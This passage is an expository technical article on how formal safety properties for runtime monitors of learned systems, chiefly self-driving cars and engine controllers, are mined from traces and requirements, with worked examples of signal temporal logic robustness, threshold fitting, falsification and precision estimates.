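# Deriving formal safety properties from requirements and operating data for monitors of learned systems

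## What is derived, from what, and for which monitor

Runtime monitoring checks a system while it operates. A separate program, the monitor, evaluates a rule on the system's signals or actions and raises an alarm when the system breaks the rule or is about to. The rule has to be a formula so that the program can evaluate it without human interpretation. Sometimes an engineer can write the formula directly, but often nobody can do this for a learned system, which has at least one part trained on data instead of programmed by hand. The formula then has to come from records of the system's behavior or from requirements written in ordinary language.

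The older alternative to monitoring is to prove, before the system runs, that no run can break the rule. Such a proof needs a model of the system and its surroundings, and nobody has an adequate model of a neural network steering through city traffic. Monitoring checks the part of a run that has happened so far and does not require a complete model (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025). In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) say monitoring is useful in self-driving cars because learned components are brittle, the environment is complex, and the car needs warning early enough to act.

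### Why the formula is missing

Missing formulas are a long-standing problem. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe them as a major bottleneck for every technique that checks systems mathematically, because people mostly write formulas by hand, which is tedious and error-prone. Learned systems make this harder because their rules often concern things that nobody can define in terms of the system's inputs. For example, a car must not hit a pedestrian, but its camera delivers a grid of numbers, and nobody can write "pedestrian" as a formula over those numbers. That is why engineers trained a network to find pedestrians. They could use the network's output in the formula ("if the detector reports a pedestrian, brake"), but then the rule would not cover pedestrians the network misses.

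Nesterini and colleagues describe the problem in general terms. Safety rules for a car refer to things like the true distance to other vehicles or the exact edge of the road. A simulator has those values, but a car on the street has only images and control signals, which have no one-to-one relation to safety. A safe situation and an unsafe one can produce the same sensor record, in which case no formula over the sensor data can distinguish them.

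### Traces and safety properties

A trace is a time-ordered record of one run. A car's trace might contain a distance reading for every tenth of a second, and a language-model agent's trace might list the actions it took in order. A property is a formula that every trace either satisfies or violates. A requirement is a sentence in ordinary language about what the system must or must not do, and people can disagree about whether a given trace meets it.

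Monitors mostly work with safety properties. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, distinguish safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens, from liveness properties, which require that some good thing eventually does. "The distance to the car ahead never falls to 5 metres or less" is a safety property; once the distance has been 4.8 metres, careful driving afterwards cannot undo the violation. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, and nobody can declare it violated at any moment, because the car might still arrive. Formally, a property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which every possible continuation also violates it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

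A monitor sees only a finite beginning of an execution, so it can detect violations of safety properties but not of liveness properties. Adding a deadline to a liveness property such as "the car eventually arrives" turns it into a safety property. If the car must arrive within thirty minutes, the monitor can detect a violation once that time has passed. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a monitor can at least check the safety part of a mixed property.

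A safety property in this formal sense need not have anything to do with people getting hurt. The definition requires only that the bad thing's occurrence be recognisable at an identifiable point. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is serving requests in the order they arrive, where the bad thing is a customer jumping the queue.

### Always, eventually, until, and by how much

People usually write these properties in temporal logic, a family of formal languages. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of events and builds its formulas from yes/no statements such as "the brake is on". "Always p" holds if p is true at every moment of the trace, and "eventually p" holds if p is true at some moment. "p until q" holds if q is true at some moment and p is true at every moment before it. Signal temporal logic (STL) has the same operators, with optional time limits, but describes numerical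 signals, so its basic statements are comparisons such as "distance greater than 5".

When a trace records numbers, a formula's robustness measures the margin by which the trace satisfies it. *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) defines robustness for each part of a formula. For a comparison such as "distance greater than 5", the robustness at a given moment is the distance minus 5. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over the whole trace, and "eventually" takes the largest.

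Suppose a car records the distances 9, 7, 5.5 and 6 metres, and the property is "always, distance greater than 5". The margins at the four moments are 4, 2, 0.5 and 1. The robustness is the smallest margin, 0.5, which is positive, so the trace satisfies the property. If the third reading had been 4.8, the robustness would have been −0.2 and the trace would have violated the property. For "eventually, distance greater than 5", the robustness is the largest margin, which is 4 for the original trace.

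The margin for "p until q" is calculated by taking, for each moment at which q might take over, the smaller of q's margin at that moment and p's worst margin before it, and then keeping the largest result. Suppose the car's speed at the same four moments is 8, 5, 2 and 0, and the property is "distance greater than 5 until speed below 1". Only the last moment has a positive speed margin, 1, and the worst distance margin before it is 0.5, so the result is again 0.5.

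The sign of the robustness gives the verdict, except that a value of exactly zero is inconclusive. The size shows how much the trace can change without breaking the property. If the robustness is 0.5, any other trace that stays less than 0.5 metres from the recorded one at every moment also satisfies the property, so a distance sensor error of 20 centimetres would not change the verdict. Robustness measures how far the trace is from breaking the formula, not how far the vehicle is from a crash. A gap of 5.5 metres scores 0.5 whether the vehicle is moving at walking pace or at motorway speed.

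### What a method has to work with

Any method that derives properties starts from a vocabulary, which is the set of signals and yes/no predicates that the properties can use. For the following car, this could be distance, speed and the number of black pixels in the camera image. If the vocabulary contains nothing about cyclists, the method cannot derive a formula about cyclists, however good the data is.

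Many methods also start from a template, a formula that is complete except for its numbers, such as "always, distance greater than *a*". Fitting the template means choosing *a* from recorded runs. If the recorded distances are 9, 7, 5.5 and 6, any *a* below 5.5 fits the data, including zero and -100. Bartocci and colleagues warn that learning only from good runs risks such over-general rules, and they recommend values at the edge of what the data allow, here just under 5.5.

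Template-free methods also search for the shape of the formula, which makes the problem worse. Neider and Roy note that when all the examples are good runs, the shortest LTL formula that agrees with them is "true". Every trace satisfies it, so a monitor running it would never raise an alarm. With both good and bad runs, one can always build a long formula that spells out where each good run differs from each bad one. It classifies every example correctly but captures no pattern, which is why miners look for short formulas.

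*A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* (Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli, 2025) covers 110 papers and identifies three main kinds of input: the system's model or source code, its traces (recorded runs), and earlier specifications, some of them in plain English. Source code is little help with a trained network, whose behaviour is encoded in millions of numerical weights. That leaves traces and written requirements, which have to be translated into formulas. A property derived from either source is a candidate until somebody has accepted it.

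Deriving properties from traces, or specification mining, began as an aid to programmers. In 1999, *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, by Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, presented the technique behind the Daikon invariant detector, which runs a program many times, records its variables, and reports relations from a fixed list of forms that held on every run. On a textbook program that sums an array, the tool recovered the textbook's own conditions. It also reported that the array length lies between 7 and 13, which was true only because the researchers had generated test arrays of those lengths. The name "specification mining" comes from *Mining Specifications* (2002), in which Ammons, Bodík and Larus learned rules about the order in which programs call a library, assuming that common behaviour is often correct. They tested the method on programs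 that use the X11 windowing system's copy-and-paste mechanism, which had a written rule in a manual. Several traces broke the rule, and the miner could not find it until an expert removed the buggy traces. Of the five programs that violated the rule, two had bugs and three used the mechanism for a purpose the manual did not cover. Gabel and Su later wrote in *Testing Mined Specifications* that generalising from observations is unsound and that mining tools commonly infer false specifications.

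Assuming that common behaviour is correct is riskier for a learned system. If a driving network often follows other vehicles too closely, a specification miner that relies on this assumption will produce a rule that allows it.

### Scoring a monitor

A monitor can raise a false alarm, flagging a safe run as unsafe, or it can miss an unsafe run. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of unsafe runs that set off an alarm. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Accuracy is the share of all runs that the monitor classified correctly. It is the most familiar of these measures but often the least useful, because unsafe runs are rare.

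In one simulated driving task, three of the older methods that Nesterini and colleagues used for comparison had respectable accuracy but missed all or nearly all of the unsafe runs. Of the 400 test runs, 69 were unsafe. Two of the methods called every run safe, which gave them an accuracy of 0.83 and a recall of zero. The third caught 2 of the 69 unsafe runs, with an accuracy of 0.80, a precision of 0.12, a recall of 0.03 and an F1 score of 0.05.

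Misses and false alarms rarely matter equally. A designer may well accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, and a mining method can reflect that preference by penalizing misses more heavily.

### Sufficient and necessary formulas

Precision and recall need labelled runs, which may not exist when a property comes from a written sentence. Without them, the formula has to be compared logically with what the writer of the sentence intended. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) calls a formula sufficient if every trace that satisfies it also meets the intended requirement, and necessary if every trace that meets the requirement also satisfies the formula.

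Suppose a car can stop within 200 metres from any speed it drives at, and the intended requirement is that it can always stop before it reaches the vehicle ahead. Then "always, distance greater than 200" is sufficient but far stricter than necessary. "Always, distance greater than 0" is necessary but not sufficient. "Always, distance greater than 5" is not sufficient, because 6 metres is too little on a motorway, and not necessary, because 4 metres is plenty in a car park.

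A monitor that enforces its property, by braking or blocking an action, needs a sufficient formula. Otherwise some run can satisfy the formula but violate the requirement, and the monitor will not intervene. Relative to the intended requirement, a sufficient formula rules out missed violations and a necessary formula rules out false alarms. People who only rely on the property need a necessary formula. For example, the designers of a second car should assume no more about the first car's behavior than the requirement guarantees.

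Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve. The formula "false" is sufficient for every requirement because no trace satisfies it, but enforcing it would prevent the car from driving at all. The best formula for an enforcing monitor is the weakest sufficient one that anyone can find.

### Three ways for a property to be wrong

The simulated driving task mentioned above also shows how differently a property can fail. A car with a camera follows another car, and a coloured box beside the road can confuse the camera. Nesterini and colleagues count a run as safe if the distance between the two cars satisfies "always, distance greater than 5 and less than 15". The variations in the next two paragraphs are invented.

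A property fitted to a few runs may not hold in others. Suppose an engineer fits the lower limit to a few runs in which the follower never came closer than 8 metres, and obtains "always, distance greater than 8". In slower traffic, safe runs at 6 metres will set off false alarms. The array length between 7 and 13 has the same problem, and the remedy is to test the property on new runs and count the errors.

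The derived property may not match what the requirement's writer meant. Suppose the requirement "when the leading car brakes, stay more than 5 metres behind it until you have stopped" is translated as "always, if the leading car is braking, the distance is greater than 5". This formula drops the "until" condition, so it is not violated if the leader taps the brake for a second and the follower then closes to 3 metres. But if the leader in every recorded run happened to hold the brake until both cars stood still, the faulty formula and the intended one agree on every trace, and the faulty one has perfect precision and recall. To find the error, someone has to think of a case where the leader releases the brake before the follower has stopped.

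A property can also match what its writers meant and still guard against the wrong thing. In the crash that Nesterini and colleagues illustrate, the car drives into a box that is not part of the rule. The rule catches the crash because the car stays behind after hitting the box while the leader drives on, and the distance between them passes 15. The researchers note that a large distance is not necessarily a safety risk, but that it arises when the car hits an obstacle. The distance is a proxy, a measurable quantity that goes along with the danger in the data without being the danger. That is a reasonable choice in the simulation. On a street, a car could clip a person at the kerb, carry on 10 metres behind the leader and satisfy the rule throughout. It would violate the rule if it stopped to let the person cross.

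Neither of the other checks would find this last fault. The method uses the distance rule to label each simulated run as safe or unsafe, then scores the learned monitor against those labels. A monitor with an F1 score of 1 would therefore reproduce all the rule's verdicts, including the one about the person at the kerb, and more runs labelled by the same rule would not reveal the fault. Asking the rule's writers whether the formula expresses what they meant would not reveal it either, because the formula does express what they meant. Conversely, "Never touch a person" addresses the right harm, but even a faithful translation of it can end up in a monitor whose detector misses half the people on the road. To find a wrong concern, someone has to compare the verdicts with harm recorded independently of the rule, such as an injury on a run that satisfied it.

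## Control software: fitting thresholds to observed behaviour

Threshold fitting became a practical engineering method in the car industry, where it was used on hand-programmed engine and gearbox controllers. Researchers at Toyota and the University of California turned to it because the written requirements they found were phrases like "better fuel-efficiency" and "resistance to turbulence", and older code often had no requirements at all. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method, and a journal version with the same title (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) extended it.

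A closed-loop model simulates a controller together with the machine it controls. One of the models studied was a car's four-speed automatic gearbox, with throttle and brake as inputs. Suppose an engineer wants the engine never to exceed 4,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) and the car never to exceed 120 mph. A simulation broke both limits, so the car fails this requirement. The method goes further by finding limits the car does keep to, which shows how far off the original ones were.

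### The loop

The engineer first chooses a template. An overshoot template could be "always, between these two times, the signal is less than *a* above its target". A settling-time template could be "from time *t* on, the signal is always within *a* of its target". Jin and colleagues collected most of their templates from designers, who already judged controllers by such measures. The engineer therefore chooses what to guard against, and the algorithm only supplies the numbers. Some templates are proxies for a vaguer goal. For example, the researchers note that the frequency of gear changes correlates with a "better driving experience".

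The second step fits the numbers to simulated runs. Suppose a signal peaks at 98, 104 and 111 in three runs, and the template is "always, signal at most *a*". Every value from 111 upwards fits, and 111 is the tightest. The template is monotonic, meaning that if a bound of 120 holds, so does every higher bound, so the algorithm can use binary search instead of trying every value. Starting from the range 0 to 200, it tries 100, which fails, then 150, which holds, then 125, which also holds, and so on. Eight checks narrow the tightest bound to between 110.9 and 111.7, and the algorithm returns the upper value because that one is known to hold.

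An engineer could find a single peak by reading off the maximum. Binary search becomes useful when a template has several unknown thresholds and time limits. Trying every combination of 100 values for each of three unknowns takes a million evaluations, whereas three binary searches of eight checks each take 24. Some templates are not monotonic, however. In "the gearbox changes from this gear to the next between *s* and *s* + 5 seconds from now", raising *s* moves the time window without making the formula consistently easier or harder to satisfy. No algorithm can decide for every template whether it is monotonic, but an automated logic solver proved it for all the gearbox templates.

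Next, a program called a falsifier searches for an input that violates the fitted formula, guided by robustness. Against a bound of 111, a run that peaks at 108 has a robustness of 3 and a run that peaks at 110 has a robustness of 1, so the falsifier tries more inputs like the second. Suppose it finds a run that peaks at 119, which has a robustness of −8 and makes the formula false. The algorithm adds this run to the other three, refits the bound to 119 and starts another search. It stops when a search ends without finding a violation.

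In Breach, the tool that Jin and colleagues extended, the user describes an input by a few numbers, such as the size and timing of a sudden change in throttle, and the falsifier tries only inputs that these numbers can describe. It picks random starting values for the numbers and improves each set by local search.

### What the engineers learned

For the gearbox model, the loop found a top speed of 155.5 mph and a top engine speed of 4,857 rpm. The researchers could check these values because both maxima occur at constant full throttle. The loop needed 120 simulations when one parameter described the input, and 2,362 with four parameters and more starting points for the falsifier.

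In another template, the car cannot reach 100 mph within a given time while keeping the engine below a given speed. Both limits are unknown, and the result depends on which one the algorithm tightens first. With time first, the car could not reach 100 mph in under 12.2 seconds. With engine speed first, it could reach 100 mph in about 50 seconds at low engine speed (3,278 rpm in the paper's text, 3,682 in a table). Both formulas are tight, and the engineer has to decide which is more useful.

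The third template was "whenever the gearbox shifts into second gear, it stays there for at least *t* seconds". Very short stays make for a jerky ride. Here the answer depended heavily on how hard the falsifier searched:

| Random starting points | Simulations | Fitted minimum stay in second gear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 1.05 s |
| 100 | 243 | 0.137 s |
| 1,000 | 1,246 | 0.059 s |

The first value is about 18 times the last. Robustness gave the falsifier little guidance because a gear is a whole number. Most small changes to the throttle leave both the sequence of gears and the robustness unchanged, so local search has no direction to follow. An engineer who stopped after 77 simulations would have had a plausible formula that was badly wrong.

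A second model, of the air-fuel control in a petrol engine, again produced two results for one template. The mixture settled to within 0.005 of its target after a time of 1.405, or to within 0.0075 after 1.244. The first result shows how closely the controller can track its target, and the second shows how fast it responds.

The third model, from industry, was an experimental controller for the air supply of a diesel engine, with more than 4,000 blocks in Simulink, a widely used modelling program. For the overshoot of the intake pressure, the falsifier found counterexamples to seven candidate formulas but none to the eighth. This took 7,000 simulations and 13 hours. Jin and colleagues do not publish the fitted values, which are proprietary.

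The settling-time template produced the most useful result. The designers wanted the pressure to settle quickly and accepted an error of up to 10% of the signal's amplitude. After four rounds, the fitted settling time had moved almost to the end of the simulation, and the error was still above the tolerance. The falsifier had found an input that kept the pressure oscillating. The designers confirmed this was a real bug, and the researchers traced it to a wrong value in a lookup table, which stores precomputed values to save the controller calculation time. The designers corrected the fault and simplified the model. The falsifier found no such oscillation in the new version after 18 rounds and 100,828 simulations.

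### What a failed search proves

When the falsifier stops without finding a violation, the engineer knows only that this search found none with these inputs and this budget. No algorithm can determine for control systems in general whether a violation exists. Complete methods exist for some restricted classes of model, but in the researchers' experience the tools that offer proofs do not scale to complex controllers. They argue that a formula that survives extensive simulation is still useful and "likely to be close to the actual requirement". That claim is reasonable for the top speed, where robustness guides the search well, but it was false for the 1.05 seconds in second gear.

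The last search on the new diesel model ended after 2,000 simulations without a violation, but this does not give a probability of violation either, because an optimiser chose the inputs instead of sampling them at random. Estimating how often a formula fails requires independent random runs. If a fraction *p* of all runs violate the formula, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* random runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 2,000 random runs contain no violation, the violation rate is at most about 0.15%, with 95% confidence.

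A rate of 0.15% would still mean 1,500 violations in a million runs. The bound on the rate also holds only for the distribution that the runs came from, so a bound based on 2,000 random motorway trips doesn't apply to mountain roads. The runs must also be different from those used to fit the threshold. The four runs that produced the bound of 119 don't violate it, but only because the algorithm chose it to fit them.

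A falsifier uses guided search and can find a violation so rare that 2,000 random runs would probably miss it. Random runs are still useful because they can show that violations are rare under the conditions sampled.

### When there are only safe recordings

The loop needs a simulator, or at least a system that engineers can safely push towards failure. They can't safely stage crashes on public roads to find where safe driving ends, and recordings from those roads are mostly of uneventful driving. Without counterexamples, the loop can't rule out the formula "true" or any other formula that is too weak, and a bound of 10,000 fits the three original runs as well as a bound of 111.

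Maximising robustness, the margin by which a formula holds, favours weaker formulas. Jha, Tiwari and colleagues point out in *TeLEx* that if "always, *x* greater than 0" holds on a set of runs, then "always, *x* greater than −100" holds by a larger margin. Their tool, also called TeLEx, needs only safe runs and a template. It replaces robustness with a score that is highest when the formula only just holds.

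Minimising the size of the margin looks like a simpler solution, but it has two drawbacks. The size of a number has a sharp corner at zero, which causes trouble for optimisers that follow slopes. An approximate solution can also end up slightly on the wrong side of zero, where the formula is false. TeLEx instead gives a comparison with margin *r* the score

1/(*r* + e^(−β*r*)) − e^(−*r*),

where β controls how sharp the peak is. Take a single reading of 111 and set β to 10. A bound of 110.9, which the reading breaks, scores −0.72. A bound of exactly 111 scores 0, 111.25 scores about 2.2, 112 scores 0.63 and 121 scores only 0.1. Increasing β moves the peak closer to the reading. For time limits, the score favours long periods after "always" and short ones after "eventually", because both make the formula stronger. Jha and colleagues prove that the score of a whole formula is non-negative exactly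 when the trace satisfies it. Because the score is smooth, their optimiser ran 30 to 100 times faster than one that does not use slopes.

Jha and colleagues tried TeLEx on 221 seconds of driving data from a car on El Camino Real in California. One template was "whenever the steering angle is at least 0.2 in either direction, the speed is at most *a*", with *a* between 15 and 25. TeLEx returned 22.01, which was 0.004 above the highest speed recorded at those steering angles. The fit is excellent, but the number describes how one car took a few bends. Nothing in the data shows that 23 would have been dangerous, or that 22 would be safe in the rain. Jha and colleagues suggest extracting such rules from good manual driving and then enforcing them on autonomous vehicles. The justification for such a rule would be someone's judgement that the driving was good.

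A tight fit can also reveal regularities that nobody programmed. In a simulation of two patrolling agents that each always moved towards the nearest intruder, TeLEx found that the agents stayed at least 4.998 grid units apart over 1,000 steps, although no rule in the program required this.

A template may still be unable to express what matters. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) describes a test of TeLEx on 20 paths through a corridor, ten on each side of an obstacle. If the template puts a single box around all the paths, even the tightest box includes the obstacle between them. The researchers also tried a template with two boxes and a switching time for TeLEx to choose. To their surprise, none of the 20 paths satisfied the resulting formula. The proof about the score does not guarantee that a numerical optimiser will find a good solution, so anyone using such a tool should run the finished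 formula on the original traces, which takes almost no effort.

### Does the method copy faults?

Jin and colleagues' method describes what a system does, so if the system is faulty, the description will include its faults. Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues anticipated this objection in their talk *Mining Requirements from Closed Loop Control Models*, where they asked, "Aren't you supposed to check if design satisfies requirements/specifications/properties?"

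If someone had installed the diesel controller's fitted settling time in a monitor without checking it first, the formula would have allowed the pressure to oscillate and the monitor would have raised no alarm. A tighter fit does not help, because even the tightest formula that fits faulty runs permits the fault. A better falsifier makes the formula more permissive, because each violation it finds loosens the bound.

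A fitted formula is a draft for an engineer to compare with what the system was meant to do. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* calls the results de facto specifications, which an engineer then refines into formal requirements. In the diesel case, the designers had a 10% tolerance in mind, and the fitted error exceeded it. When the researchers discussed the oscillation with the designers, the designers confirmed that it was a bug. The 0.059 seconds in second gear also needed interpretation. It came from a quick change from first through second to third, and the researchers ran a separate check for the clearly undesirable case in which the gearbox drops straight back to first.

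This reply is good if someone already has an expectation to compare the number with. Control engineers usually do, because overshoot and settling time are standard measures in their field. The reply is much weaker for a number like 22.01, which had no intended value.

Jin and colleagues also propose using fitted formulas to check later versions of a controller. This check catches any change that makes the behaviour worse than the fitted bound. But if the bound was fitted to a faulty version, the check will not catch the same fault if it is repaired and later returns.

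### Searching for the formula's shape

A template also limits what a method can discover. Jin and colleagues left the search for new templates to future work, and much of the later research pursued it. Fan and Kong's *Survey of Signal Temporal Logic Specification Mining* lists 14 papers published since 2020. Nine of them use no template, but only two can generate new runs during the search.

Formulas do not form a continuous range. A threshold can move from 111 to 112, but there is nothing halfway between "always" and "eventually". *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) identifies this as the obstacle to optimising formulas directly. The number of possible formula structures also grows quickly, even before any thresholds are set. Three signals, each with an upper or a lower limit, give six comparisons. Putting "always" or "eventually"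 in front of each makes twelve formulas, and joining two different ones with "and" or "or" gives another 132.

Enumerative search tries possible formula shapes, usually from short to long, and fits the thresholds of each. Without a size limit, it may never stop. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025), which learns formulas that separate good probabilistic models from bad ones, sets a limit for this reason and to prevent overfitting. Jha, Tiwari and colleagues (2019), in a later version of *TeLEx*, avoid listing every shape by building larger formulas step by step from smaller ones, using the robustness of the parts to guide the search. Their method still needs only safe runs, whereas most methods that search for shapes learn from runs labelled good or bad.

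Decision trees break the search for a formula into small choices. In a method described by Bartocci and colleagues, the algorithm starts with a list of simple templates, such as "always, *x* below *a*", and picks the one that best separates good runs from bad. It then repeats this within each of the two groups created by the split. Each path through the tree that ends in "good" becomes one part of the final formula. Large trees can fit the training runs too closely and produce uninformative formulas, so a later version of the method prunes them.

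*A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* (Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that generates random formulas, fits the thresholds of each, and keeps the better half. It then recombines and mutates these to produce new formulas, and repeats the process. A formula's score is its average robustness on good runs minus its average on bad runs, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. If a formula averages 3 on good runs and −1 on bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, it scores 2. In tests on ship movements and the breathing of ventilated patients, the paper reports formulas that were generally shorter and easier to read than those of a decision-tree method, at similar speed and accuracy. However, a formula can score well even if a few bad runs satisfy it, and a safety monitor using that formula would miss those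 runs.

Embedding-based search turns each formula into a list of numbers so that an optimiser can move between formulas in small steps. *Bridging Logic and Learning* (Candussio, Saveri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that produces these numbers by comparing each formula with 512 or 1,024 fixed reference formulas. Two formulas count as similar if they give similar robustness values on the same signals, so "always, *x* below 5" lies close to "never, *x* at least 5". To turn the numbers back into a formula, the researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 78,000 pairs of formulas and number lists. The formulas it produces are often simpler than the originals and close to them in meaning.

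When this method measures how close two formulas are, it weights signals by their probability under a distribution that the researchers choose. Two formulas that disagree only on very rare signals will therefore look almost identical. This is the method's weak point for safety, because the rare signals may be the crashes, where the difference between the formulas matters most.

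## Simulated driving: a monitor learned from safe and unsafe runs

Road recordings contain few crashes, but a simulator can produce as many as a researcher wants. Nesterini and colleagues used one to collect safe and unsafe runs of camera-guided cars, and searched for short STL formulas that distinguish the two. The formulas could use only signals available inside the car, and had to classify each run 100 simulation steps before it ended, when there might still be time to react.

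### Two records of each run

The researchers saved two records of every run. The first held the simulator's own values, such as the true distance to the car ahead. The second held what the car could observe, such as the number of black pixels in the camera image or the sizes of the boxes an object detector draws around things it recognises.

The researchers labelled each run by checking its true values against a rule. In the lead-follower scenario, the distance had to stay between 5 and 15 metres at all times. If the whole run satisfied the rule, its observable record went into the safe set, and otherwise it went into the unsafe set. Before adding a record to either set, the researchers cut off its last 100 steps. The mining algorithm's input therefore included neither the true distance nor the crash, and the algorithm could separate the two sets only by earlier signs.

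Nesterini and colleagues look for the formula with the lowest cost on the runs they collected. A stricter approach would be to require a formula that accepts a record only if every run that could have produced it is safe, but they consider this too conservative because in practice it would exclude most records. They also assume noise-free sensors, so that the same run always gives the same record.

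In the second scenario, a broken-down car stands in the left lane of a three-lane road behind three traffic cones. The car under test approaches in the middle lane and has to move right. A neural network detects the cones, and the car starts changing lanes when it estimates that they are less than 15 metres away. A run is safe if the true distance to the cones always stays above 0.75 metres, which the researchers take as the radius of a cone.

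Each scenario had 2,000 training runs and 400 test runs, with random starting positions and random changes to the scene, such as the colour of the box beside the road. About 15% of the lead-follower runs and 5% of the traffic-cone runs were unsafe.

### How the search works

The engineer first writes a grammar, which lists the signals, comparisons and operators a formula may contain. Unlike a template, a grammar also leaves the formula's shape open, within limits. Here the grammar allowed every STL operator except "until", and a formula could have at most seven operators and comparisons.

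The algorithm searches for a formula by simulated annealing. It draws a random formula from the grammar and fits its thresholds. It then replaces a random part of the formula with a new random part, fits the thresholds again and compares the costs. If the new formula has a lower cost, the algorithm continues from there. If its cost is higher, the algorithm continues from it with probability e^(−increase/temperature). The temperature starts high and falls during the search. A formula whose cost is 0.2 higher has an 82% chance of being accepted at temperature 1 but only a 14% chance at temperature 0.1. Early on, the search can therefore leave a poor region by passing through worse formulas, and later it mostly makes small improvements. It stops after 50 rounds, or sooner if the cost falls to 0.05.

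The cost function deals with the shortage of unsafe runs. Suppose a batch has 200 training runs, 30 of them unsafe. The formula "true" classifies every run as safe, so it misclassifies 15% of them. A useful formula might catch 24 of the 30 unsafe runs but raise 34 false alarms, so it would misclassify 20%. A miner that minimises the plain error rate will therefore choose "true".

Nesterini and colleagues calculate one cost for false alarms and one for misses, and add them. Each cost has the following parts:

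- the share of that class the formula gets wrong, so that 6 misses among 30 unsafe runs count as much as 34 false alarms among 170 safe ones
- half the average size of the robustness on the wrongly classified runs, so that a narrow error costs less than a confident one
- a penalty of 2 if the formula gets more than 70% of the class wrong.

The researchers scale all signals to between 0 and 1, so the first two parts can't exceed 1.5 together, and the penalty outweighs them. In the example, "true" misses every unsafe run, so its cost is at least 3. The useful formula has a cost of 0.2 for its misses, 0.2 for its false alarms and at most 1 for the margins, so its total is much lower, at most 1.4. However, the cost jumps at 70%, which makes it harder to optimise.

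Because the search is random, the researchers ran it ten times, each time on a different batch of 200 runs, and combined the ten resulting formulas by voting. Under total robustness voting, the monitor adds the ten robustness values and calls the run safe if the sum is positive. Suppose seven formulas hold by a margin of 0.05 each and three fail by 0.2 each. A majority vote gives "safe", but the sum is −0.25, so total robustness voting gives "unsafe". Largest robustness voting uses the verdict of the formula with the largest margin in either direction, which is also "unsafe" here. Both methods treat the margin as a measure of confidence, although it only measures how far a signal is from a threshold.

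### Results in the two scenarios

In the lead-follower scenario, the monitors caught on average 53 of the 69 unsafe test runs with either voting method. The three comparison methods caught at most 2. They were an ensemble of decision trees, an STL miner that uses a decision tree, and an STL miner that tries formulas in turn.

| Scenario and method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
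| Lead-follower, either robustness vote | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Traffic cones, total robustness | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Traffic cones, largest robustness | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Traffic cones, ensemble of decision trees | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Traffic cones, decision-tree STL miner | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Traffic cones, enumerative STL miner | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

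With the traffic cones, the three comparison methods were slightly more accurate than the new monitors but useless. The decision-tree STL miner trained in under a second because it accepted the first formula it considered, which was "true". The new method needed about 16 hours to learn ten lead-follower formulas and 1.3 hours for the traffic cones, where runs were about a quarter as long. This training time does not slow down the finished monitor.

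The comparison somewhat favours the new method. The older methods minimise the error rate, and with so few unsafe runs in the data, this leads them to classify every run as safe. They also needed runs of equal length, so the researchers had to cut the training runs into segments. A harder test would give the older methods a cost function that weights the two classes equally. The experiment provides convincing evidence that the cost function matters, but weaker evidence about whether this search beats other searches.

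The averages for the traffic cones also obscure large differences between training repetitions. A method that calls every run safe has an accuracy of 0.94, so about 24 of the 400 runs were unsafe. The total robustness monitors missed about one of these on average, but their accuracy of 0.93 means about 28 errors per monitor, so roughly 27 were false alarms. A monitor with 23 correct alarms and 27 false ones has a precision of 0.46, well below the reported average of 0.81. The average accuracy and precision are compatible only if a few of the ten training repetitions produced monitors with many false alarms while the others produced hardly any. An engineer who trains such a monitor once should therefore test that monitor rather than rely on the average.

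Nesterini and colleagues also varied the warning time. With 50 steps instead of 100, the traffic-cone monitors predicted perfectly, but the researchers suspect that 50 steps may be too few to avoid the crash.

### Precision when danger is rarer

About one in six of the lead-follower test runs were unsafe. A car on the road would fail far less often, so the monitor would face a very different mix of runs. The paper reports that the F1 score stayed stable when the share of unsafe runs in the training data fell from 15% to 5%. This result is useful to developers who have few unsafe runs to train on, but it does not show how well the monitor would perform where unsafe runs are rare.

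The paper's figures allow a rough estimate, not made in the paper itself, of the monitor's precision when unsafe runs are rare. With 53 correct alarms and a precision of 0.95, the monitor raised about 3 false alarms on the 331 safe runs, a rate of 0.9%. Suppose that only 1 run in 1,000 is unsafe and that the monitor's detection and false alarm rates stay the same. Among 100,000 runs, it would catch 77 of the 100 unsafe ones and raise about 905 false alarms on the 99,900 safe ones. Its precision would be 77/(77 + 905), or about 8%.

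Three false alarms are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.6%, so the precision could be anywhere from 3% to nearly 30%. For half of the alarms to be right, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 1,300 safe runs. By the rule of three, showing that it meets this rate would take about 3,900 safe test runs with no false alarms.

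Whether 8% is acceptable depends on how the car responds to an alarm. Twelve brief slowdowns for each real danger may be acceptable, but if the car makes an emergency stop on a motorway, the false alarms could cause more crashes than the correct ones prevent.

### What the formulas check

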